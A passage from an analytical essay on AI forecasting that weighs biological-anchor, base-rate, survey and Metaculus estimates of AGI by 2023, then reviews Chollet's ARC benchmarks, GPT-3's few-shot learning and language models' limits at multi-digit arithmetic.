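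Cotra's year-by-year forecasts start in 2025, so they include no figure for the early 2020s, but that figure would have to be well below 8 percent. She thought the model probably overestimated the probability of early dates because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation. The results also depend heavily on the inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her best guess for 2036 was 18 percent, but conservative assumptions gave 2 percent and aggressive ones gave 45 percent.

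### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method in 2021. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, sets out his case. Yudkowsky saw no reason why an artificial mind should need about as much computation as a natural one, or as much as evolution used, since cars don't have legs, planes don't flap their wings, and telescopes differ from eyes by many powers of ten in nearly everything that matters. He also thought the method had a bad record, because Moravec had been wrong and such forecasts, including Cotra's, tended to put AGI about thirty years away.

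Yudkowsky expected researchers to find new methods that would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and he thought this would probably bring AGI sooner. He reluctantly suggested that a better comparison for training would fall somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. By Cotra's figures, that range runs from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is too wide to forecast with.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make. She had asked when it would become affordable to train one giant model with the algorithms of 2020, without claiming that AI would be built that way. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky valued the method for setting limits on the date. He reasoned that if brute force would work by a certain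 year, AGI should arrive by about that year, and a cleverer method could only make it earlier.

This is a good defence of Cotra's work, but it weakens any case against early AGI that relies on that work. If her dates are a rough upper limit, they can't by themselves show that AGI by 2023 was unlikely. One would also have to believe that no method needing far less compute was about to appear, and the brain comparison gives little evidence about that.

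No such method had appeared by 2026, according to Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. It finds that progress stayed fairly smooth and came mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. Her main mistake was to expect that these two together would improve training about 3.6-fold a year, when the actual rate was about 10.7-fold. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and she admitted that she had done very little research on algorithms. Tom Davidson's later version of her model put AGI in 2043, but it gives 2030 with the measured rates.

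The correction matters less for the early 2020s. Over three years, annual growth of 3.6-fold multiplies effective compute by 47, and 10.7-fold by about 1,200. Starting from GPT-3, the faster rate gives the equivalent of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms by 2023. Cotra's lifetime estimate is still about 26 times that amount, and the brain-sized network with the lowest compute requirement needs about 260,000 times as much. Someone who accepted her comparisons and correctly predicted the growth rate would still have thought AGI by 2023 unlikely.

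### How often does research like this succeed?

Davidson had already tried a method that needs no theory of the brain. His "semi-informative priors" (2021) use little more than the fact that people had been trying to build AGI for decades and had failed. The method begins with *p*, the chance of success in the first year of the effort. Each year of failure then lowers the estimate a little, because it suggests that the problem is harder than it might have been. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

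$$\frac{m}{\frac{1}{p} - 1 + n + m}$$

Davidson started the count in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field. He chose *p* by looking at how often other ambitious research goals and world-changing technologies had come off, and settled on about 1/300, with 1/1,000 and 1/100 as reasonable alternatives. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so for the three years to 2023

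$$\frac{3}{300 - 1 + 64 + 3} = \frac{3}{366} \approx 0.8\%$$

Even if *p* were close to 1, meaning that success in 1956 had looked almost certain, the formula would give no more than 3/67, or 4.5 percent, because researchers should have solved a problem that easy at some point in 64 years.

The choice of what to count matters more. An optimist could argue that serious attempts began only in 2012, with AlexNet, which leaves eight years of failure. Or progress might depend on computation rather than time, so that each doubling of the largest training run counts as one attempt. If computation doubled every 18 months from 1956 to 2012, as in Moore's law, that makes about 37 attempts. AlexNet to GPT-3 adds 19 more, and GPT-3 to GPT-4 another 6. The table shows the chance of success in the three years to 2023, or over the 6 doublings that led to GPT-4.

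| Chance at the first attempt | Years since 1956 | Years since 2012 | Doublings of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1/100 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 1/50 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 3.9% | 15% | 8.5% |

Within Davidson's range for *p*, counting doublings roughly doubles the answer, mainly because the same period then contains six attempts instead of three. In the last column, *p* is the chance of success at the first doubling, not in the first year. Getting well above 5 percent requires believing both that the effort really began in 2012 and that it had about a one-in-ten chance of success each year. There may have been good reasons to believe this, such as the scaling laws, but they don't come from the base rate.

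Davidson combined several ways of counting and estimated about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. The method deliberately ignores most of what people knew about AI, so it works best as a starting point. GPT-3 should have raised the estimate, but by a limited amount. To move from a 1 percent chance that AGI was imminent to even odds, a person would need evidence about 100 times more likely if AGI was imminent than if it was not. GPT-3 wrote impressive text but failed at simple arithmetic, so it was not evidence that strong.

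Some people defended higher numbers by arguing that, since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, giving it a 10 percent chance in the next ten years is only modest. *Thoughts on short timelines* objects that the same reasoning would give 10 percent to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the financial system. If there were ten such events and they were independent, the chance of at least one within the decade would be 65 percent, but historically such events have been much rarer than that. The essay put the chance of AGI within ten years of late 2018 at no more than 1 or 2 percent. Davidson's formula, with *p* at 1/300, gives 2.7 percent for the same period.

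The essay also cites financial markets, where people lose money for being wrong and prices showed no sign that investors expected AGI soon. This argument resembles Cotra's about companies and has the same weakness. Prices reflect what investors have noticed, and in 2018 few of them were paying attention to language models.

### What researchers expected

AI Impacts, the research group that had criticised OpenAI's compute figures, ran the largest surveys of experts. Katja Grace and her colleagues there wrote to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They ran the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, though the last came after the years in dispute. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also asked when machines could do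 the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Answers | 50% chance of "every task" | 50% chance of "every occupation" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of "every task" by 2025, so the figure for 2023 must have been below 10 percent. In the autumn of 2023, when the researchers could try GPT-4, the 10 percent date was 2027. *The case for AGI by 2030* adds that the same survey gave a 25 percent chance by 2032. The typical expert was clearly impressed, since the middle date moved 13 years closer in a single year, but did not think that AGI had arrived. However, the question sets a very high standard, since a machine could match most people at most things without beating the best worker at every task.

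The last column is a reason to distrust the dates. A machine that does every task better than people should also do every occupation better, yet the researchers' forecasts for occupations were about 70 to 100 years later than those for tasks. Individual researchers probably didn't contradict themselves, because Grace's team put the two questions to different people. But the gap suggests that many of them were reacting to the wording and had no settled forecast.

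In the 2020 talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Asya Bergal, who worked at AI Impacts, reports that the economist Robin Hanson asked researchers with at least 20 years in their field how far it had come towards human-level ability in that time. They said 5 to 10 percent, which at a steady rate puts human-level AI 300 to 400 years away. Respondents to Grace's survey, who generally had much less experience, answered a similar question, and their answers implied about 36 years. Even the answers from respondents with 20 years' experience implied only about 140 years.

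Bergal suggested that progress had been slow for a long time and then sped up. Extrapolating from the past 20 years would then give a distant date and extrapolating from the past five a near one, so both groups of experts could be describing the same history. If so, the survey answers depend mostly on whether respondents expected the recent pace to last, and they were not obviously better able to judge that than anyone who had read the scaling laws.

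The researchers also underestimated AI on smaller questions. *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that in 2023 they expected AI to manage simple Python programming only by 2025, although it could probably already do so. This suggests that their dates for human-level AI were also somewhat too late, though a two-year error on one skill doesn't show how large the error was across all skills.

### A forecast with fixed criteria

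The forecasting site Metaculus tried to avoid vague wording by listing tests. Its question about the first "weakly general AI" requires a single system to do four things:

1. Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former competition for chatbots.
2. Score at least 90 percent on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense.
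3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified, so four separate programs sharing a menu would not qualify. For example, it should be able to explain its exam answers or describe what it is doing in the game.

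"Weakly" is a fair description, since a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs. The tests were therefore the easiest standard that forecasters used, and AGI by 2023 should have looked most likely under them. Yet in early 2022 the median forecast was still around 2040. It fell into the late 2020s that spring, when Google presented PaLM and DeepMind presented Gato. GPT-3 had not produced a comparable drop, and GPT-4 moved the date by only a year or so, apparently because forecasters had already come to expect a system like it.

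GPT-4 came close on the tests that involve text. OpenAI reported 87.5 percent on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style problems, and a score on SAT mathematics at about the 89th percentile. But nobody outside the company could check how many SAT exams were in its training data. There was also no demonstration of GPT-4 learning *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game is difficult because a player has to take a long series of correct actions before earning any points, so a system learning by trial and error rarely earns points to learn from. Knowledge from text helps little unless the system can also learn from playing.

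### Money, methods and motives

Bergal asked whether anyone could put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years below 5 percent. She considered both expert opinion and computation. Like OpenAI, she saw that rising spending could not sustain the growth of training runs for long. She calculated that if the growth continued, a single run would cost nearly 1 percent of US economic output by 2022. Hardware was not improving nearly fast enough to make up the difference. Growth did slow, but the models kept improving quickly. Bergal had allowed for this because she thought better algorithms might compensate.

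She also asked whether neural networks could reach general intelligence at all. Some computer scientists doubted that networks could form causal models or acquire the built-in assumptions about the world that people rely on. Others worried that AI might automate a few easy jobs but disappoint on the rest, as self-driving cars had, and that investors might pull out before it became general. Bergal found the evidence too thin to settle either point and declined to answer her own 5 percent question. Her caution looks right for 2020, although her question covered a period almost seven times as long as the one that ended in 2023.

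In 2019, some critics argued that forecasts that reach the public are too early on average, because research leaders who promise quick success tend to attract more money. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros, but many scientists considered it a failure by 2013. Fear of a rival can also attract funding. When Japan launched a large AI programme in 1982, some American researchers exaggerated the threat to win government support, as colleagues later admitted privately.

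The critics also complained that people in the field punished doubters. When Marcus wrote that deep learning could not reason, several prominent researchers replied that everyone already knew this, or that he should propose his own solution. The critics pointed out that a person doesn't need a better method to be right that an existing one won't work.

This argument is a good reason to discount statements like Sutskever's in 2018, since OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing. Some employees of AI companies reportedly predicted that AGI would arrive between 2020 and 2025, which is the kind of error the critics would expect. But a motive for making a claim doesn't make it false. People with the same motives published the loss curves of 2020, which held up when other companies trained their own models. The critics themselves did not claim to know that AGI was more than 20 years away.

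Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, had little sympathy for bold forecasts. He disliked predicting AGI by guessing the brain's computing power and extending Moore's law until computers match it. The evidence still led him to shorten his own timelines in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020), where he defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (at least 95 percent) economically valuable work. He published his probabilities for AGI and revised them in Irpan (2024).

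| Chance of AGI | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2020 | Forecast in January 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan admitted that the exact years came from a gut feeling. He had changed his mind partly because GPT-3 learned from ordinary web text. In 2015 he had expected progress to stall because people would have to label ever more training examples by hand, and GPT-3 removed that limit. He had also judged the difficulty of AGI by the tools of the day and forgotten that tools improve. He now credited computation with 65 percent of progress, up from 50 percent.

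Irpan then made himself write the most believable story he could in which AGI came soon. In it, someone builds a useful product from a model at least as large as GPT-3, and the income from customers pays for larger training runs. In 2020 he thought too many things had to go right for this to happen, but by 2024 most of them had, beginning with ChatGPT. He had also expected it to be very hard to make a text predictor follow a user's intentions, but further training on examples of instructions turned out to be enough.

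If we spread Irpan's 10 percent chance of AGI by 2035 evenly over the 15 years, about 2 percentage points fall before the end of 2023. In 2020 he correctly predicted how progress would continue, but ten months after GPT-4's release he still gave AGI only a 10 percent chance by 2028. The date by which he gave it a 50 percent chance had not changed, because he thought that if scaling stopped working, finding a replacement would take a long time.

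## Learning new tasks from few examples

GPT-3's ability to learn from ordinary web text impressed Irpan, but François Chollet had already given a reason for caution in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a system can become very skilled by training on enormous amounts of data and still have little intelligence, because intelligence depends on how little a system needs in order to learn something new.

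### Buying skill

A chess program can play well because programmers gave it the rules and a search procedure. OpenAI's Dota 2 program played well because it practiced an enormous amount. Neither success is much evidence of how well the program would play an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs Chollet's tests, writes that developers with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can "buy" skill. It defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as people do.

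Leaving out some weights, Chollet's formula is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \left(\text{skill reached} \times \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}\right)$$

The average covers a chosen scope of tasks, which for human-like intelligence means the tasks that people can learn. The difficulty of generalising is how much of the solution the system has to work out beyond what its training gave it. A system that has memorised the answers gets no credit because this difficulty is zero. Prior knowledge is the information about the task that the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on an equally difficult task, but one needed a hundred times as much knowledge and experience, that one gets a hundredth of the credit.

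The text that GPT-3 trained on could count as experience or, if learning is taken to start when a user types a prompt, as prior knowledge. Chollet's formula puts both in the denominator, so the text lowers the score either way. Nobody can calculate the actual score, because Chollet's quantities, like Legg and Hutter's, depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which cannot be computed in general.

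*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. This seems right, since a patient cares much more about a surgeon's skill than about how quickly the surgeon learned it. Chollet's definition is most useful for the part of AGI that the other definitions handle badly, namely how a system responds to a task that nobody prepared it for.

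### The puzzles

Chollet built ARC to test this. He made 1,000 puzzles by hand, published 800 and kept 200 hidden. Each puzzle has demonstrations, usually two to four, and each demonstration is a pair of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

An easy puzzle in this format has several coloured shapes in the first grid, one above another. In the second grid, the top and bottom shapes are missing and the others are in the same place. A person might first suspect that the rule removes the smallest shapes, then notice a pair of grids where a small shape remains. "Remove the top and bottom shapes" fits every pair, so the person applies it to the new grid, even if that grid has more shapes or other colours.

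Guessing doesn't work, because every cell has to be right. A three-by-three grid with ten possible colours can be filled in a billion ways, and ARC grids go up to 30 by 30. The puzzles are supposed to need only knowledge that people have from birth or early childhood, such as that the world contains objects, how to count a few of them, and simple geometry. Chollet left out language on purpose, so a model that had read the whole web would have no obvious advantage over a child.

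### Scores up to 2023

In 2020 the competition site Kaggle ran a contest on 100 of the hidden puzzles. The winning program had 142 hand-written grid operations, such as rotating a grid or picking out an object, and searched for a sequence of them that reproduced the demonstrations. It then ran that sequence on the test grid (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023).

| Solver | Puzzles | Format | Score within three attempts |
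| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 400 public training puzzles | Pictures | 76% |
| People | 400 public evaluation puzzles, which are harder | Pictures | 64% |
| Winning program of 2020 | 100 hidden puzzles | Grids of numbers | 21% |
| First and second programs of 2020 combined | 100 hidden puzzles | Grids of numbers | 31% |

The combined score of 31 percent was still the record in late 2023. Chollet has since given GPT-3's score as 0 percent. Later language models did only slightly better. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports that several groups had tried language models on parts of ARC by then, and that the best results with plain text prompts were around 10 to 12 percent. Such prompts replace each colour with a digit, so a row of red, blue, black and blue cells becomes 2 1 0 1.

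These figures fit Chollet's view of language models, but they also show a weakness in his test. The highest-scoring programs hardly learned anything, because their skill came from useful operations that programmers had supplied in advance. The winner wrote, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI". ARC tasks require limited prior knowledge, but programmers can build in more than the tasks require, so the score alone doesn't measure how efficiently a program learns.

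The human scores, which come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), are lower than one might expect for puzzles that are supposed to need only a child's knowledge. The study tested 1,729 people recruited online, each on a handful of puzzles. An earlier study had found a score of 84 percent, but on only 40 of the easier puzzles. On the harder set, people's first attempts were right only 48 percent of the time, and a sixth of the participants solved none of the puzzles they got. Yet for 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one of the ten or so people who tried succeeded. A typical person therefore fails many ARC puzzles, and a machine that fails a third of them could still be at an average human level, though the machines of 2023 were well below that.

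### Easier puzzles and a better prompt

A solver might get an ARC puzzle right by luck or by a trick that works only on that puzzle. Moskvichev and colleagues made ConceptARC to check for this. They chose 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", "copy" and "top and bottom", and wrote ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle. A solver that understands a concept should solve most of that concept's 30 test grids, however different they look.

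| Solver | Format | All 480 test grids | 48 simplest test grids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Pictures | 91% | 95% |
| Winning program of 2020 | Grids of numbers | 52% | 81% |
| GPT-4, no solved example | Grids of numbers | 19–25% | – |
| GPT-4, with instructions and a solved example | Grids of numbers | 33% | 65–69% |
| GPT-4V, the version that accepts images | Pictures | – | 23–25% |

Everyone had three attempts here too. The second GPT-4 row comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who wrote a fuller prompt because they thought the original might not have explained the task properly. GPT-4 did much better with the new prompt but remained far behind people. Its best score was about 60 percent, on telling top from bottom in flat scenes, and its worst was 13 percent, on picking objects out of a grid. People scored at least 83 percent on every concept, and many of their mistakes were near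 misses, such as copying an object to the right place and then deleting the original.

The human average is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded 67 of 482 participants for careless work or empty explanations, but this cannot account for a gap of nearly 60 points. The 95 percent figure for the 48 simplest grids includes all participants.

Differences in how the puzzles were presented make a fair comparison harder. People look at a picture, while GPT-4 reads a long string of digits in which two cells that touch vertically may be thirty numbers apart. GPT-4V received the pictures but often could not say correctly what was in them, so its score is mostly evidence about how well it interprets images. The text scores are better evidence about reasoning. Misunderstanding the format does not explain GPT-4's failures on the text version, because every answer it gave in the original tests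 was a properly formed grid.

### GPT-3 and learning to learn

People who thought AGI was near also cared about learning from few examples, and they thought GPT-3 was a breakthrough in it. Brown and colleagues tested eight models of different sizes. Scores generally rose with model size and with the number of solved examples in the prompt, and larger models gained more from the examples.

One task was to restore a word that had stray punctuation and spaces between its letters. The full-size GPT-3 got about 8 percent right from instructions alone, 45 percent after one example and 67 percent with as many examples as the prompt could hold. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per test. BERT-Large, a Google model that had been the standard choice for such work, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned systems scored 89, but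 GPT-3 used far fewer examples.

Brown and colleagues called this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and described it as one loop of learning inside another. In the outer loop, training slowly adjusts the model's parameters over billions of words. Ordinary text is full of repeated patterns, such as a list of countries with their capitals, and a model that detects the pattern partway down the list will predict the rest better. Training therefore favors picking up patterns quickly. In the inner loop, the trained model picks up patterns in the prompt.

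If this is right, the slowness of the outer loop is less damaging than Chollet's formula makes it look. Evolution was also a slow outer loop, and it produced animals that learn fast. General intelligence would depend on how good the inner loop is.

### Does the prompt teach anything?

Sceptics replied that the examples in a prompt only show the model which task the user wants, out of the thousands it met in training, and don't teach it a new one. A prompt with three English words and their French translations doesn't contain the French for a fourth, so GPT-3 must have learned its French in training. GPT-3's gain on LAMBADA may have a similar explanation, since the examples apparently just clarified the format.

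Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 had clearly learned translation during training, but that it was more likely to learn to repair scrambled words from the examples in its prompt, since such words rarely appear in normal text. Their results on that kind of task were mixed. Even with a full prompt of examples, GPT-3 correctly read only about one in two hundred words spelled backwards, though a child can learn the rule from one example. The failure may have something to do with tokens, as with GPT-4's trouble recognising letters. Still, a model with a general ability to learn rules from examples should have done better.

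ConceptARC is a cleaner test of the sceptics' reply that prompts only point to tasks a model has already learned. The 800 public ARC puzzles had been online since 2019, so a model may have been trained on them. ConceptARC's puzzles came out in May 2023, two months after GPT-4, so GPT-4 was very unlikely to have been trained on them. If the sceptics were right, GPT-4 should have solved almost none of these puzzles, but it solved up to a third of them, and two thirds of the simplest.

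So the strong form of the reply is wrong, at least for GPT-4. A weaker form still stands, in which the model can combine familiar pieces if the combination is not too strange. People presumably also solve ARC puzzles by combining familiar pieces, and the 2020 winner literally did so. People managed nine in ten of these combinations and GPT-4 managed one in three, so GPT-4 seems to have a real but weak version of the same ability.

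Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of how language models' scores on different benchmarks vary together. They found a strong common factor but concluded that it resembled acquired knowledge, with little sign of the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. They suggested the name "artificial general achievement".

### A child's words and a model's

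By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is more than 2,000 times as many. The comparison is not quite fair, because a child also sees, touches and asks questions, and starts with whatever evolution built in. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, so children can't inherit a large store of facts. If evolution explains the gap, it is probably because it produced a better way to learn.

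Needing many examples to learn a task often doesn't matter if the model ends up just as skilled. A company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, so training that costs millions costs little per user. People use translation programs, for example, even though the programs are trained on far more text than a person needs to learn a language.

The 2025 forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that learning from few examples matters a great deal, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Its main example is AlphaStar, which needed 60,000 years of playing StarCraft II against itself (Cotra's count is higher). A human professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game over 2,500 times faster. Many skills lack such a supply of practice.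 For instance, there are almost no public recordings of psychotherapy sessions or confidential business negotiations.

The post also makes the better point that a skill includes adapting when things change. Only about a thousand people played at AlphaStar's rank, and some top players suspected that its results levelled off because these opponents met it repeatedly and learned its habits. AlphaStar could not learn theirs, so it might have the advantage over a person in a best-of-five match but lose it over a hundred games in a month.

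These are good reasons to think that AlphaStar was not generally intelligent, but weaker reasons to think that its successors can't be. AlphaStar had a slow outer loop and practically no inner one, whereas a language model can learn something from its prompt, though it forgets it after the conversation. The post's confident conclusion also rests on the claim that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. That claim is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited its GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

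### ARC after 2023

Scores on the first version of ARC rose quickly once models could reason at length. A 2024 contest offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85 percent of a hidden set of puzzles. The best entry, which used a language model that trained itself further on each puzzle's demonstrations, solved about 54 percent. In December 2024 Chollet and his colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, on another 100 private puzzles. It scored 76 percent on a low setting and 88 percent on a high one, and Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". By 2026 the best models scored about 98 percent.

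*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, 2025) examined whether such models solve the puzzles the way people do. The team gave ConceptARC to three reasoning models and had them write down the rule as well as the answer. With text prompts and one attempt, o3 got 77 percent of the grids right, compared with 73 percent for people. But the models' rules relied on the intended concept considerably less often than people's did.

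On the puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rule that sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. The rule fit all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The digits are an arbitrary code, so no one looking at the coloured picture would have thought of using them. Gemini, however, was given digits, and using them is understandable for a solver that doesn't know the code is arbitrary. When the models were given pictures, their scores fell to between 4 and 29 percent, but they often stated the right rule and then failed to produce the grid. A score can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability, and this presumably applied to GPT-4 as well.

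The headline scores also left out efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Chollet's definition was about efficiency from the start, so a high score at a huge cost does not satisfy it.

ARC Prize responded with harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses grid puzzles designed to be hard for systems that had beaten the first version by using a lot of computation. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24 percent, although contest programs have to run on a small computing budget. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that a definition tied so closely to one type of puzzle may end up measuring skill at those puzzles.

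ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, partly meets this objection by replacing the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. About 500 members of the public tried the games before release, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, the two leading models that spring.

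OpenAI complained in July that the test setup was partly to blame because it discarded the model's reasoning between moves. When that reasoning was kept and long histories were condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official setup. OpenAI had an interest in making this claim, but later results supported it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a score of 62.7 percent for Astra on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's memory features switched on, Astra scored 99.9 percent.

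In that second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game. De Freitas had said in 2022 that large networks would have no trouble doing something close to this. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines, and admits that they didn't. It still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

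Astra may have learned each game from less play than a person, but counting its actions leaves out the training that made this possible. Chollet's 2019 formula still puts that training in the denominator as a very large number, which lowers the score, while by the standard of GPT-3's supporters it hardly matters. ARC Prize's latest test is in practice closer to the supporters' standard. This seems sensible, since few people would refuse to call a machine a fast learner just because it had been trained for a long time.

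### What this means for the models of 2023

Later systems built on language models scored well on learning unfamiliar rules from a few examples, so anyone who thought in 2023 that such systems could never do this was wrong. The scores don't show that GPT-4 could do it, because the systems that did well had training in long reasoning that GPT-4 lacked.

Some evidence suggests that models of that generation could do more than plain prompts brought out. LeGris and colleagues describe a 2024 system built on GPT-4o that solved 42 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in two attempts, compared with 60 percent for people. Chollet put GPT-4o's score without such help at 5 percent, on a different set of puzzles. The system had GPT-4o generate about 8,000 short programs per puzzle, tested them on the demonstrations and took a vote among the best. GPT-4o could therefore often write the right rule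 among thousands of wrong ones, but a person who needed that many guesses would not be considered a quick learner.

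## Reasoning, facts and models of the world

GPT-4 was poor at finding unfamiliar rules, but a lot of useful thinking only requires applying rules that are already known. Sceptics thought language models were bad at this too. They argued that the models could not reason reliably through several steps, made up facts, and had no real picture of the world their text describes. These complaints are easier to check than most claims about AGI, because the sceptics usually published the questions that models got wrong, and anyone could try them on the next model.

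### Marcus's complaint about extrapolation

Marcus made many of these criticisms before GPT-2 existed. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten weaknesses of the method, including that neural networks needed too much data, coped badly with small changes to a task, could not tell causes from correlations and gave answers that nobody could fully trust. He traced many of these weaknesses to the fact that networks did well on cases between their training examples and badly on cases outside that range.

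In a number-copying experiment Marcus ran in 1997, networks trained only on even numbers returned 14 when he gave them 15. More recent systems had similar trouble. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36 percent. Marcus did not want to abandon deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver, a good tool that can't do every job.

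Marcus wrote that deep learning "lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition". His example was "schmister", defined as a sister aged between 10 and 21. A person given that definition knows at once whether they have any. Two years later, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words, and it used them sensibly. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote about people screeging at each other, though it misspelled the word. Using a new word in a sentence is easier than working out which relatives are schmisters, but in-context learning was the kind of mechanism that Marcus had said was missing.

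The complaint about extrapolation lasted longer. Arithmetic is a good test of it, because there are always larger numbers than those in the training data.

### Sums and products

GPT-3 had no calculator, so it could only add by methods it had learned from text. Brown and colleagues gave it some solved examples, then tested it on 2,000 random problems of each type.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
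| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched its training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, reports that their accuracy at arithmetic depends heavily on how often the numbers appear in text. A proper method of addition would work equally well on rare numbers, so GPT-3 probably used an unreliable method and relied heavily on familiar examples.

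GPT-4's trouble was easier to see in multiplication. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, but its accuracy dropped to nearly zero as the numbers got longer.

The middle digits of a product are hard because they depend on so much at once. Take 347 × 682 = 236,654. To find the hundreds digit, you add 7 × 6, 4 × 8 and 3 × 2, which makes 80, and then the 6 carried over from the tens column. The total is 86, so you write 6 and carry 8. In general, if $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, then digit *k* of the product is

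$$c_k = \Big(\sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}\Big) \bmod 10$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column to the right. A model that answers immediately also has to write the leftmost digit first, although the carries start on the right.

The first and last digits of a product are easier to get right. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and their first digits are a good guide to the first digit of the answer. Dziri and colleagues found that models learned these shortcuts and so got some digits right even when the whole answer was wrong.

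They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had practised but did much worse on larger ones. Extending the training to 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, did not help with the larger sizes. Marcus would have predicted this, but the Transformer's design may not be the cause. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares a network fine-tuned in the ordinary way with one that first trained on written-out steps, which the researchers gradually removed. Only the second network learned to combine all the digits needed for each column.

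### Writing out the steps

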